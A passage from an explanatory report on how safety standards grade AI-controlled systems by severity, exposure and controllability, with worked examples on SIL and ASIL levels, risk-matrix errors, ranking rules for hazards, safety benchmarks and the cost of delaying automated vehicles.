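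These are sensible measures, but the note contains no severity grades, exposure estimates or minimum tests. It also covers settings as different as a waterworks and a railway, so operators would still have to assess their own sites. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. On the web page for its *Concept Note*, last updated in April, NIST invites people to join a group that will comment on the work. The draft that NIST released on 9 December is for the successor to the whole framework, which may affect the profile's content.

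### When the context changes after approval

This assessment describes the context at one moment, and the context is likely to change. If the hospital opens an outpatient clinic beside the robot's corridor and the number of people in its path doubles to 40 an hour, expected collisions double from 12 to 24 a year, even with the same software. Controllability can also fall. Staff who have often seen the robot stop may no longer watch it, and if the share of people who fail to get clear rises from 20% to 30%, expected collisions rise by half.

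The usual response is for the deployer to restrict the system's use, monitor the context and reassess the risk when something changes. Restricting use can be very effective. In the pavement example, keeping the robot indoors during rain and low sun would prevent 10% of its encounters with people but more than two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

Monitoring works only if the deployer measures the right things. After the clinic opens, the hospital should expect six collisions in three months instead of three. But even with the old traffic, there would be an 8% chance of six or more, so the staff could attribute them to chance. A people counter on the corridor door would show the change within days, because the daily count would rise from 200 to 400. The robot's detector can't reliably check its own miss rate, since it doesn't record the people it misses. The hospital would need a separate sensor,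 or someone to review a sample of video.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, recommends different responses to sudden and gradual changes in a robot's surroundings. If a door opens into an area that nobody has cleared, the robot should make a safe stop at once. If the surroundings gradually drift from those in which the robot was certified, the operator should have it recertified or revise its permitted operating conditions. Eide and Holt have not tested this scheme. They advise against reducing the robot's authority in response to gradual drift, because the robot itself has not become worse. This advice seems mistaken where people could get hurt, because recertification could take months and a lower speed limit would protect patients in the meantime.

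Someone also has to notice that a reassessment is due. Under the 2014 medical framework, IMDRF expects manufacturers to monitor problems that customers report and to review a product's category when they make a change that alters its stated use. If a hospital starts using the same software on sicker patients, the manufacturer has made no such change and may not hear about the new use, so the hospital would have to start the reassessment itself.

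## How do severity and context determine how much safety work is required?

Engineers decide how much safety work a system needs based on how badly it could hurt someone and how its surroundings affect the danger. Many industries do this by assigning an integrity level to each safety function, such as an emergency stop. The level sets how often the function may fail, how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test it, or both.

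Industries decide how much safety work is required in different ways. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers calculate how much a function has to reduce the risk. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 rate severity, exposure and controllability. Contractors who follow the US military standard combine severity with the amount of control the software has.

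### Calculating the risk reduction

Suppose an AI program controls the heater of a chemical reactor, and a separate shutdown system cuts the power if the reactor gets too hot. The program lets the reactor overheat about once every two years. Without protection the reactor would then burst, and in one case in five a worker would be close enough to die. The unprotected risk is:

0.5 overheatings per year × 0.2 deaths per overheating = 0.1 deaths per year

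The company has decided to tolerate one death in 50,000 years from this hazard, or 0.00002 a year. It therefore has to reduce the risk by a factor of:

0.1 / 0.00002 = 5,000

A mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten reduces the risk by a factor of 10. The shutdown system must provide the remaining factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the reactor overheats.

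The engineer then looks up the safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from an industry group, lists the bands for functions needed only occasionally. The last column is for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
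| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The shutdown system needs SIL 2. Without the relief valve, it would have to reduce the risk by the whole factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. It would also need SIL 3 if the company kept the valve but tolerated only one death in 500,000 years.

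The chance of failure depends partly on how often the shutdown switch is tested. Suppose the switch jams about once in 250 years and nobody notices until the next test. With a test every year, a jam lasts six months on average, so the switch is out of action 0.2% of the time and just meets the target. With a test every ten years, it is out of action 2% of the time, which is only good enough for SIL 1.

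A driverless warehouse truck needs its person detector hundreds of times a day, so its engineers measure dangerous failures per hour rather than the probability of failure each time the detector is needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the permitted failure rate then equals the tolerable hazard rate. If the truck's owner tolerates one failure to stop for a worker in 1,000 years, and the truck runs for 3,000 hours a year, the limit is one failure in 3 million operating hours, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

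The image classifier described at the start missed a worker about once every five days, or every 50 hours of operation if the truck runs ten hours a day. Even SIL 1 requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, 2,000 times as long. The truck's maker would need another device, such as a laser scanner, to take over the emergency stop.

### Adding up three ratings

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers rate the severity, exposure and controllability of a possible failure in a particular driving situation, then look up the ASIL for that combination in a table. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding the three class numbers gives the same answers.

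| Sum of the classes | Level |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The shortcut doesn't work if any rating is zero, because a failure rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL, whatever its other ratings. Of the 36 remaining combinations, half are classed as QM and only one as D.

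If a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian in town, a collision at 50 km/h has a severity rating of S3. Exposure is rated E4 because pedestrians are near city roads much of the time. The controllability rating then depends on the driver. The ratings in this example are illustrative.

| Car | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car with an attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
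| City car with a driver who glances away | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| City car with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Driverless car that uses only motorways | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | B |

The same detector needs level B when an attentive driver is ready to brake and level D when there is no driver. Restricting the driverless car to motorways, where pedestrians are rare, lowers the level to B again.

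Adding the classes makes sense because most of them represent roughly tenfold steps, so they behave like logarithms. Adding the exposure and controllability classes therefore roughly multiplies the chance of being in the situation by the chance of failing to avoid the harm. The severity classes are not based on tenfold steps, but ISO 26262 in effect treats the step from S2 to S3 as equal to a tenfold increase in exposure. This is a judgement about how much worse a probable death is than a severe injury.

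Engineers base the three ratings on what would happen if the detector failed, not on how often it fails. The resulting level determines the maximum allowed failure rate. For random hardware faults, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D, and less than one in 10 million hours at levels B and C.

### Severity and software control

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* has a separate method for assessing the risk from software, because finding the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best". Engineers can estimate how often a switch jams by testing a thousand identical ones. But software is usually written for one application, so it has no comparable history, and every copy has the same faults.

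*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation (Smith, 2012), describes the method. Engineers start with a hazard and its severity, work out how much control the software has over the hazard, look up a software criticality index, and check whether the developers have done the work that the index requires. The table shows the five categories of control and the index for each severity.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
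|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
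| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the level of rigour, which is the minimum set of analysis and testing tasks.

| Index | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
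|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None | Not applicable |

A driverless truck could kill someone, so a failure of its person detector is catastrophic. If the detector alone decides when to brake, it is in category 1 and has an index of 1. Adding a laser scanner that can stop the truck on its own moves the detector to category 2, but the index is still 1. The index would be 2 only if another system had to confirm the detector's decision to proceed and the truck had several independent safeguards. The developers could then omit the code analysis.

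A developer who skips a required task doesn't automatically fail, but the programme manager, the government official in charge of the purchase, must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk in the right-hand column. The decision is recorded, so it is clear who chose not to pay for the work.

The software table looks like a risk matrix but doesn't include likelihood, and the Department of Defense states that it is "not an assessment of risk". By the earlier figures, the delivery robot would seriously injure people about 40,000 times as often in the hospital as in the warehouse. But if it could kill someone at either site and its software had the same control, the index would be the same. Exposure affects the separate assessment of the whole system's risk, but not the minimum work on the software. ISO 26262 would take into account how empty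 the warehouse is, but would rely on someone's estimate of this.

Contractors have also found that the military standard gives too little detail. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the standard provides "little definition" of which safety measures suit which risk, and uses the automotive standard to fill that gap. In a 2024 briefing on plans to revise MIL-STD-882E, DeLuca reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in it.

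### What a higher grade requires

Engineers usually examine a system in finer detail when its grade is higher. At the military standard's index 3, they check what the software should do and how its main parts fit together, and at index 1 they also read the code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) breaks the process into 13 tasks, from planning to maintenance. For code analysis, engineers first decide which functions and modules to examine and what to look for.

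Testing becomes more demanding too. Suppose the truck's program contains this rule:

if (person ahead OR sensor fault) AND truck moving, then brake

A single test with a person in front of the moving truck would run the braking command. A stricter method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes at least four tests:

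| Person ahead | Sensor fault | Truck moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

If a programmer's mistake made the truck ignore sensor faults, the second and third tests would reveal it, but the single test would miss it. ISO 26262 highly recommends this method only at level D. According to the US Navy study *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), this method is one of the techniques that the military system adds at index 1 to those for index 2.

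Higher grades also require checks by people who are more independent. Under the current edition of IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), extends minimum levels of independence to other checks, including verification and validation. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

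The grade can also determine how many copies of a component the system needs. Under IEC 61508, if between 60% and 90% of a complex device's failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics, one device can normally support SIL 1. SIL 2 needs two, so that the function survives if one fails, and SIL 3 needs three. Better diagnostics reduce the number needed.

Medical-device software has a simpler scheme. In every class, the manufacturer writes down the requirements, tests the finished system and manages later changes. For class B, which covers lesser injuries, it also documents the architecture and checks each unit of software and how the units work together. For class C, it adds a detailed design for every unit and stricter criteria for accepting the code. When choosing a class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail, so careful programming can't justify a lower class.

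The committee that maintains the medical standard, IEC 62304, wants to simplify the scheme further. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the committee's draft replaces class A with level I and both B and C with level II. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, reported in July 2026 that the new edition might not appear until 2029. It also reported that a German committee had discussed letting manufacturers bring back something like classes B and C within level II. Manufacturers evidently see some value in doing less work for software that could cause only a minor injury than for software that could kill someone.

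A higher grade can require much more development work. Krisper writes that reducing a borderline function from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, though he gives no data for this figure. Engineers can compare the failure rate of hardware such as a switch with the target, but for software a high grade mainly shows that the developers followed a demanding process. The draft of IEC 61508 makes this distinction clearer by separating the SIL that a function needs from the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved, a measure of confidence that they have avoided design errors.

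### Splitting a requirement between redundant parts

A company can sometimes use two less dependable components instead of one very dependable one, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in a permitted split add up to the original level. A level D requirement can be split into two level B requirements, or a C and an A. The driverless city car might detect pedestrians with a camera system and a separate radar system, each developed to level B, provided that either can trigger the brakes.

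The arithmetic behind this is attractive. If each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each system's misses have a cause that also disables the other, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The chance that both miss is then approximately:

(0.95 × 1/1,000)² + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/20,000

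The pair is about 50 times worse than in the simple calculation. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so eliminating every unrelated miss would hardly change the result. Giving the radar its own power supply would help more.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to see. Two cameras from different manufacturers may both fail in low sun. Two programs written by separate teams may follow the same specification, which omits the case of a person lying in the road. Two detectors trained on the same images may have trouble detecting the same people. Krisper writes that the parts have to be independent, redundant and diverse, and that meeting these conditions raises costs steeply. A company that splits a level D requirement to save money therefore has to spend some of the savings on looking for connections between the parts.

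The reactor calculation relied on the same assumption. It multiplied the relief valve's factor of 10 by the shutdown system's factor of 500, which is valid only if no single fault can disable both.

### Can a risk matrix rank hazards correctly?

Engineers often rank hazards with a risk matrix, a table that converts categories of likelihood and severity into a risk level. MIL-STD-882E contains one, and some companies use matrices to assign SILs instead of doing the full calculation. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argued that such tables can put risks in the wrong order.

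Krisper repeats an example from Cox about environmental damage, in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. An older edition of the military matrix gives the second machine the higher risk level because each of its spills is larger, even though it spills less in total.

The same thing can happen with deaths in the current edition. A hazard is "occasional" if its probability over the life of a machine is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, using the standard's example figures. It is "remote" between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Suppose a factory has these two hazards:

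| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm crushes a worker | 0.002 (occasional) | 1 | 0.002 | High |
| A gas leak fills a workshop | 0.0009 (remote) | 20 | 0.018 | Serious |

The gas leak has nine times as many expected deaths but a lower risk level. This is because the matrix puts any number of deaths in the same top severity category, and because a probability of 0.0009 is just below the boundary of the next probability category.

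Cox's most worrying result is that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one when likelihood falls as severity rises. For example, if both are measured from 0 to 1 and likelihood = 0.75 − severity, a hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05 and a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.035. A simple two-by-two matrix that counts anything above 0.5 as high rates this hazard medium because its severity is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low because neither value is above 0.5.

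On this line, every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard rated low has a risk above it. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of one medium and one low hazard in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Real hazards could plausibly follow this pattern, because companies tend to work hardest on preventing the worst accidents, which makes them rarer.

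Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors and gave each infection a severity score. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition that worried Cox, but the matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones.

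The researchers produced ranking errors only after adding four invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 as low. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the real data contained no infections in the two highest risk categories, where a mistake would matter most. The low-risk category also covered a thousandfold range, so the matrix couldn't help anyone choose between the risks in it.

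Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as a quick way to present complex information and get results from a workshop. In a later version, Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings within their scope but compares them to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. A team that discusses the gas leak may well notice the 20 workers and move it up the list. This defence depends on people overruling the matrix when it's wrong, which they can do only if they have kept the original numbers.

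Some errors come from badly designed risk matrices. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, examined papers that used these matrices. Most had coloured them inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Better colouring would fix this, but putting a wide range of values into one category would still lose information.

ISO 26262's tenfold classes reduce these errors without removing them. Suppose two failures are both S3. The first involves a situation that takes up 9% of driving time, and 9% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm, so it is classed as E3 and C2 and gets level B. The second involves a situation that takes up 11% of driving time, but only 2% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm, so it is classed as E4 and C2 and gets the stricter level C. Multiplying the percentages shows that the level B failure is nearly four times as likely to hurt someone.

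Krisper proposes replacing risk matrices with probability ranges. This is clearly better where a company has injury and exposure data, as for the pedestrian collisions. For new software, a company often has neither a failure rate nor a history of accidents, and a precise calculation based on invented numbers could be wrong by more than one category. A sensible compromise is to sort risks with the matrix first, then calculate those near a category boundary and those that could kill several people.

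### Arguing a grade down

A lower grade saves money, and the people who choose the ratings often work for the company that would save it. They have the most discretion over the exposure rating. ISO 26262 lets engineers base it on either how long a situation lasts or how often it occurs, and Krisper points out that switching between the two can change the result completely.

A car reversing out of a driveway might fail to detect a child behind it. Measured by duration, the exposure is E2, because reversing takes ten seconds of a 30-minute journey, or 0.6% of the driving time. Measured by frequency, it is E4, because the car reverses on almost every journey. If the failure is S3 and C3, E2 gives level B and E4 gives level D. Frequency is the more convincing measure here, because the detector has to work every time the car reverses, however briefly. An engineer with a deadline might still prefer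 to use duration, because level B requires less safety work.

A manufacturer could also lower the grade by dividing a situation into pieces small enough that each looks rare. Pedestrians crossing a city street are E4, but pedestrians crossing at night, in rain, near a bus stop might be E2. The manufacturer may also be too optimistic about the driver, rating controllability C1 without testing people who have spent an hour watching a car steer itself.

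Under ISO 26262, engineers must not choose situations in a way that inappropriately lowers the level, and they should choose the higher level when there is reasonable doubt. Someone independent of the development department also has to review the ratings. These rules should stop the crudest attempts to lower the level, but the reviewer may work for the same company, and "reasonable doubt" is a matter of opinion. The best protection is probably to write down the evidence for each rating, such as a count of pedestrians or a trial with ordinary drivers, so that an outsider can check it.

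In the military system, developers need formal approval to use alternative versions of the tables, and the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities allow changes to the recommended tasks only if both the buyer and the developer agree. Requiring both to agree is a useful check when their interests differ, but a weaker one when both want the system delivered on time.

A lower grade can also be legitimate if the company has made the system less dangerous. For AI functions in weapons and other naval systems, Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend redesigning the system to give the AI less control, because engineers can't fully carry out the code analysis that index 1 requires on a trained model. In their fictional test case, two walking robots deliver hazardous packages, and an image-recognition program guides them over the last stretch. Giving a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic.

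Requiring an operator to confirm the recipient's identity before the robot releases the package would be a step towards a lower index. The operator would need a clear view, enough time and a way to identify the recipient without relying on the program. An operator who just agrees with the program, like the dermatologist who always accepts the algorithm's answer, would not justify the lower grade.

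## Why should the most severe risks come first?

The automotive, military and medical schemes all require the most work on failures that could kill or disable someone. A company could reasonably start instead with whatever hurts the most people or costs the least to fix. The case for starting with severe harm rests on four premises, none of which is enough alone.

### The four premises

Nobody can reverse a death or a permanent injury. If a warehouse truck bruises a worker, the company can pay for the missed shift, correct the software and leave the worker about as well off as before. If the truck kills the worker, any compensation goes to the family. A company can therefore learn about bruises by trial and error, but it has to find a fatal hazard before the first accident. Irreversibility is the strongest reason to address the most severe risks first, although it doesn't show how many bruises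 would be as bad as a death.

Safety resources are also limited. If a company has 12 hazards to analyse in the ten weeks before a launch, and each takes one engineer five weeks, four engineers can analyse only eight of them. The company therefore has to choose which hazards to analyse first, but limited resources alone don't show that it should choose by severity.

Engineers can often judge severity when they can't judge probability. Before anyone has written a truck's person detector, they can tell from the truck's weight and speed that it could crush someone, but measuring how often the detector fails could take thousands of hours of driving. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it either high or low, so a company can't assume a probability is small because nobody has measured it. Engineers can start by ranking risks by severity, but they should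 revise the order once they have data on likelihood. Severity is harder to judge for software that gives advice, because it depends on who follows the advice.

Finally, rare extreme events can dominate total loss. Suppose that accidents that kill ten times as many people are only five times as rare:

| Deaths per accident | Average frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once a year | 1 |
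| 10 | Once in 5 years | 2 |
| 100 | Once in 25 years | 4 |
| 1,000 | Once in 125 years | 8 |

The largest accidents account for more than half of the expected deaths, yet there is a 92% chance that ten years of records contain none of them. If accidents at each step were instead 20 times as rare as those at the step before, the last column would read 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and accidents with one death would account for more than half of the expected deaths.

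One robotaxi crash can kill only a few people, but a faulty update could reach every car in the fleet on the same day. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern about general-purpose models, which could fail in several high-stakes fields at once because many products depend on them.

### Three ranking rules

People who agree that severe risks should come first may have different rules in mind. They could rank hazards by severity alone, by expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity), or by expected harm with extra weight for severe injuries. Suppose a factory has these three hazards, with severity measured in years of healthy life lost:

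| Hazard | Frequency | Healthy life lost each time |
|---|---|---|
| A truck kills a worker | Once in 250 years | 40 years |
| A robot arm disables a worker's hand | Once in 20 years | 6 years |
| A worker strains a wrist clearing a jammed robot | 40 times a year | 0.01 years (about 4 days) |

For the extra-weight rule, the factory multiplies the expected harm by 3 for deaths and by 2 for permanent injuries. The three rules then give these scores and ranks:

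| Hazard | Severity alone | Expected harm per year | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 40 (first) | 0.16 (third) | 0.48 (second) |
| Disabled hand | 6 (second) | 0.30 (second) | 0.60 (first) |
| Strained wrists | 0.01 (third) | 0.40 (first) | 0.40 (third) |

Each rule puts a different hazard first. Severity alone is the weakest basis for a final ranking, because the truck would still come first if it killed someone once in ten million years. Expected harm avoids that problem but depends on a probability that the factory may have guessed. The extra-weight rule depends on the chosen weights. Multiplying deaths by 4 instead of 3 would move the truck to the top.

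Tripling the weight of a death has the same effect as raising its severity from 40 years to 120, so the extra-weight rule is expected harm with different severity figures. Keeping the weight separate is still useful because it lets readers see how much of the ranking comes from injury data and how much from a value judgement.

NIST's wording doesn't fully match any of these rules. The passage on serious injury and death in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is closest to severity alone, since it sets no minimum likelihood. But it groups serious injury with death, so it puts the truck and the robot arm above the strained wrists without ranking the truck against the robot arm. NIST's general advice on priorities is closer to expected harm. The phrase "potential risk" is also ambiguous, because it could cover any conceivable death or only deaths with an appreciable likelihood. Extra weight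 is probably the best compromise between these passages, though NIST gives no weights.

NIST asks for urgency and thoroughness, but neither requires spending the most money on the most severe risk. The factory could analyse the truck hazard first and in the most depth, then spend most of its budget on preventing wrist strains. Suppose a $2,000 tool would halve the strains, while removing the truck hazard would cost $100,000. The tool would do about 20 times as much good per dollar, even with deaths given triple weight. None of the three rules includes the cost of the remedy.

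### Many small risks

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. Some authors call this the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that, in the strict sense, the paradox is that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each participant.

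In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a group of people for 29 years and concluded that most future dementia cases will arise among people at normal risk. Most of the high-risk people in the study did not develop the disease.

AI products could show the same pattern. Suppose a surgical robot treats 10,000 patients a year and kills one in 1,000 of them, while a health chatbot has 500 million users and its advice kills one in 5 million of them a year. The robot is 5,000 times as dangerous to each person, but it kills 10 people a year and the chatbot kills 100. A grading scheme based only on the risk per use would require more work on the robot than on the chatbot. ISO 26262 has this limitation, because its exposure rating is the same for ten cars as for ten million.

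This is a good argument for counting users, but it doesn't undermine the case for putting the most severe risks first, since both products kill people. The strained wrists are a harder case because the injuries are minor. By the table's figures, 4,000 strained wrists equal one death. Anyone who thinks no number of strained wrists could outweigh a death will reject that calculation, and better data won't settle the disagreement.

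Rose's pattern doesn't always hold, either. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that when many cases arise in a high-risk group, targeting that group can be more efficient. For example, when the hospital robot's detector often missed people with wheelchairs or crutches, that small group accounted for 27 of the 30 expected collisions, so the hospital should reduce their risk first.

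Rose favoured both treating people at high risk and reducing everyone's exposure, according to *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*. Health services can do the first while governments do the second, as Finland did by halving the salt in processed foods. A factory can similarly use separate budgets, giving its safety manager a yearly sum for frequent minor injuries and its engineers another for rare severe ones.

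Reducing strains and preventing truck accidents suit different methods. The manager can try a new tool and see within months whether strains fall, while the engineers may never see the accident they are trying to prevent. Separate budgets also stop one frightening scenario from using up all the money. But somebody still has to decide how to divide the money, which again raises the question of whether the most severe risks should come first.

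### Imagined catastrophes and everyday harm

Giving priority to severe harm can also draw effort away from protecting people who are already getting hurt. If an imagined accident would kill a billion people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and it outranks a known hazard that kills 500 people a year. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is one death a year, and the known hazard ranks higher. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the ranking depends on a guess.

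Expert surveys don't remove this difficulty. An undated slide presentation on NIST's website reports that experts gave each of the top AI risks a 7% to 22% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They considered each of the 24 risks on their list more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, that would mean at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The experts may believe that, or they may have given 5% to anything they couldn't rule out. These estimates are a good reason to investigate the risks but a poor basis for ranking them.

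A company can limit the diversion by asking for a specific chain of events that would lead to the harm before it commits much money, and by paying for a short study to check whether each step is possible. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers who can't yet measure a risk's probability and consequences should at least document how they looked for it and reduced it, so that an outsider can check their work. They also argue that developers don't always have to choose between addressing extreme harm and everyday harm, since many harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe.

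Routine tests of AI models usually ignore severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which can count an insult and instructions for suicide equally. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

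Yu and colleagues recommend the expected-harm rule. To make the likelihood more realistic, they adjust test results for how often people make each kind of request:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. Their inputs give these results:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered per million requests |
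|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last two results differ from the paper's printed figures, which don't follow from its formula. A developer who looked only at frequency would rank self-harm last. An answered self-harm request would have to do about 800 times as much damage on average as an answered request for sexual content for the two categories to have equal expected harm. That is plausible if even a few answers to self-harm requests contribute to a death. The formula also treats every refusal as harmless, although a curt refusal could hurt someone in a crisis.

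### The cost of delaying a safer system

A long, thorough safety process can lead to deaths by delaying a system that would be safer than what people use now. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls this perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of automated vehicles, since any work that delays them indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime.

RAND, a US research organisation, published the best-known estimate of this harm in 2017. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares road deaths with and without automated cars. Users enter assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become.

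The researchers ran 500 scenarios. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reported that early sales saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all cases and over 30 years in every case. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios in detail:

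| | Early sales | Late sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At launch in 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

These are projections from 2017, and nobody could buy such a car in 2020. The model also doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. In Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

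A simplified version of the calculation starts with the more than 37,000 US road deaths in 2016 that RAND's article reports. If automated cars drive 10% of the miles and are 10% safer, they save about 370 lives a year. If they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save about 27,000. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes later, when the cars are common and much safer. The estimated benefit of early sales depends mainly on the researchers' assumption that early sales make this happen sooner.

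RAND's main report, *The Enemy of Good*, calls it implausible that driverless cars could improve rapidly without widespread use. Waymo's record since then casts some doubt on this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, even though they had driven only about one mile for every 4,400 driven by people. The comparison covers injuries rather than deaths, and as Collision Repair Mag reported, it leaves out freeways because Waymo did not operate on them during the study period.

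Now that a safer system exists, the harm from delay is easier to estimate. Waymo calculated in June 2026 that its cars prevent about one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. At that rate, stopping the whole service for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes if its passengers travelled the same distance with human drivers. This is the company's own estimate, but it is large enough that a regulator should consider it before ordering a general halt.

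Total deaths can fall while one group of road users becomes less safe. If automated cars halved deaths inside cars from 80 to 40 but doubled cyclist deaths from 10 to 20, the total would fall from 90 to 60. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends comparing major and minor injuries as well as deaths, and checking whether pedestrians and cyclists bear more of the risk. Waymo does well on one part of this test, reporting 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

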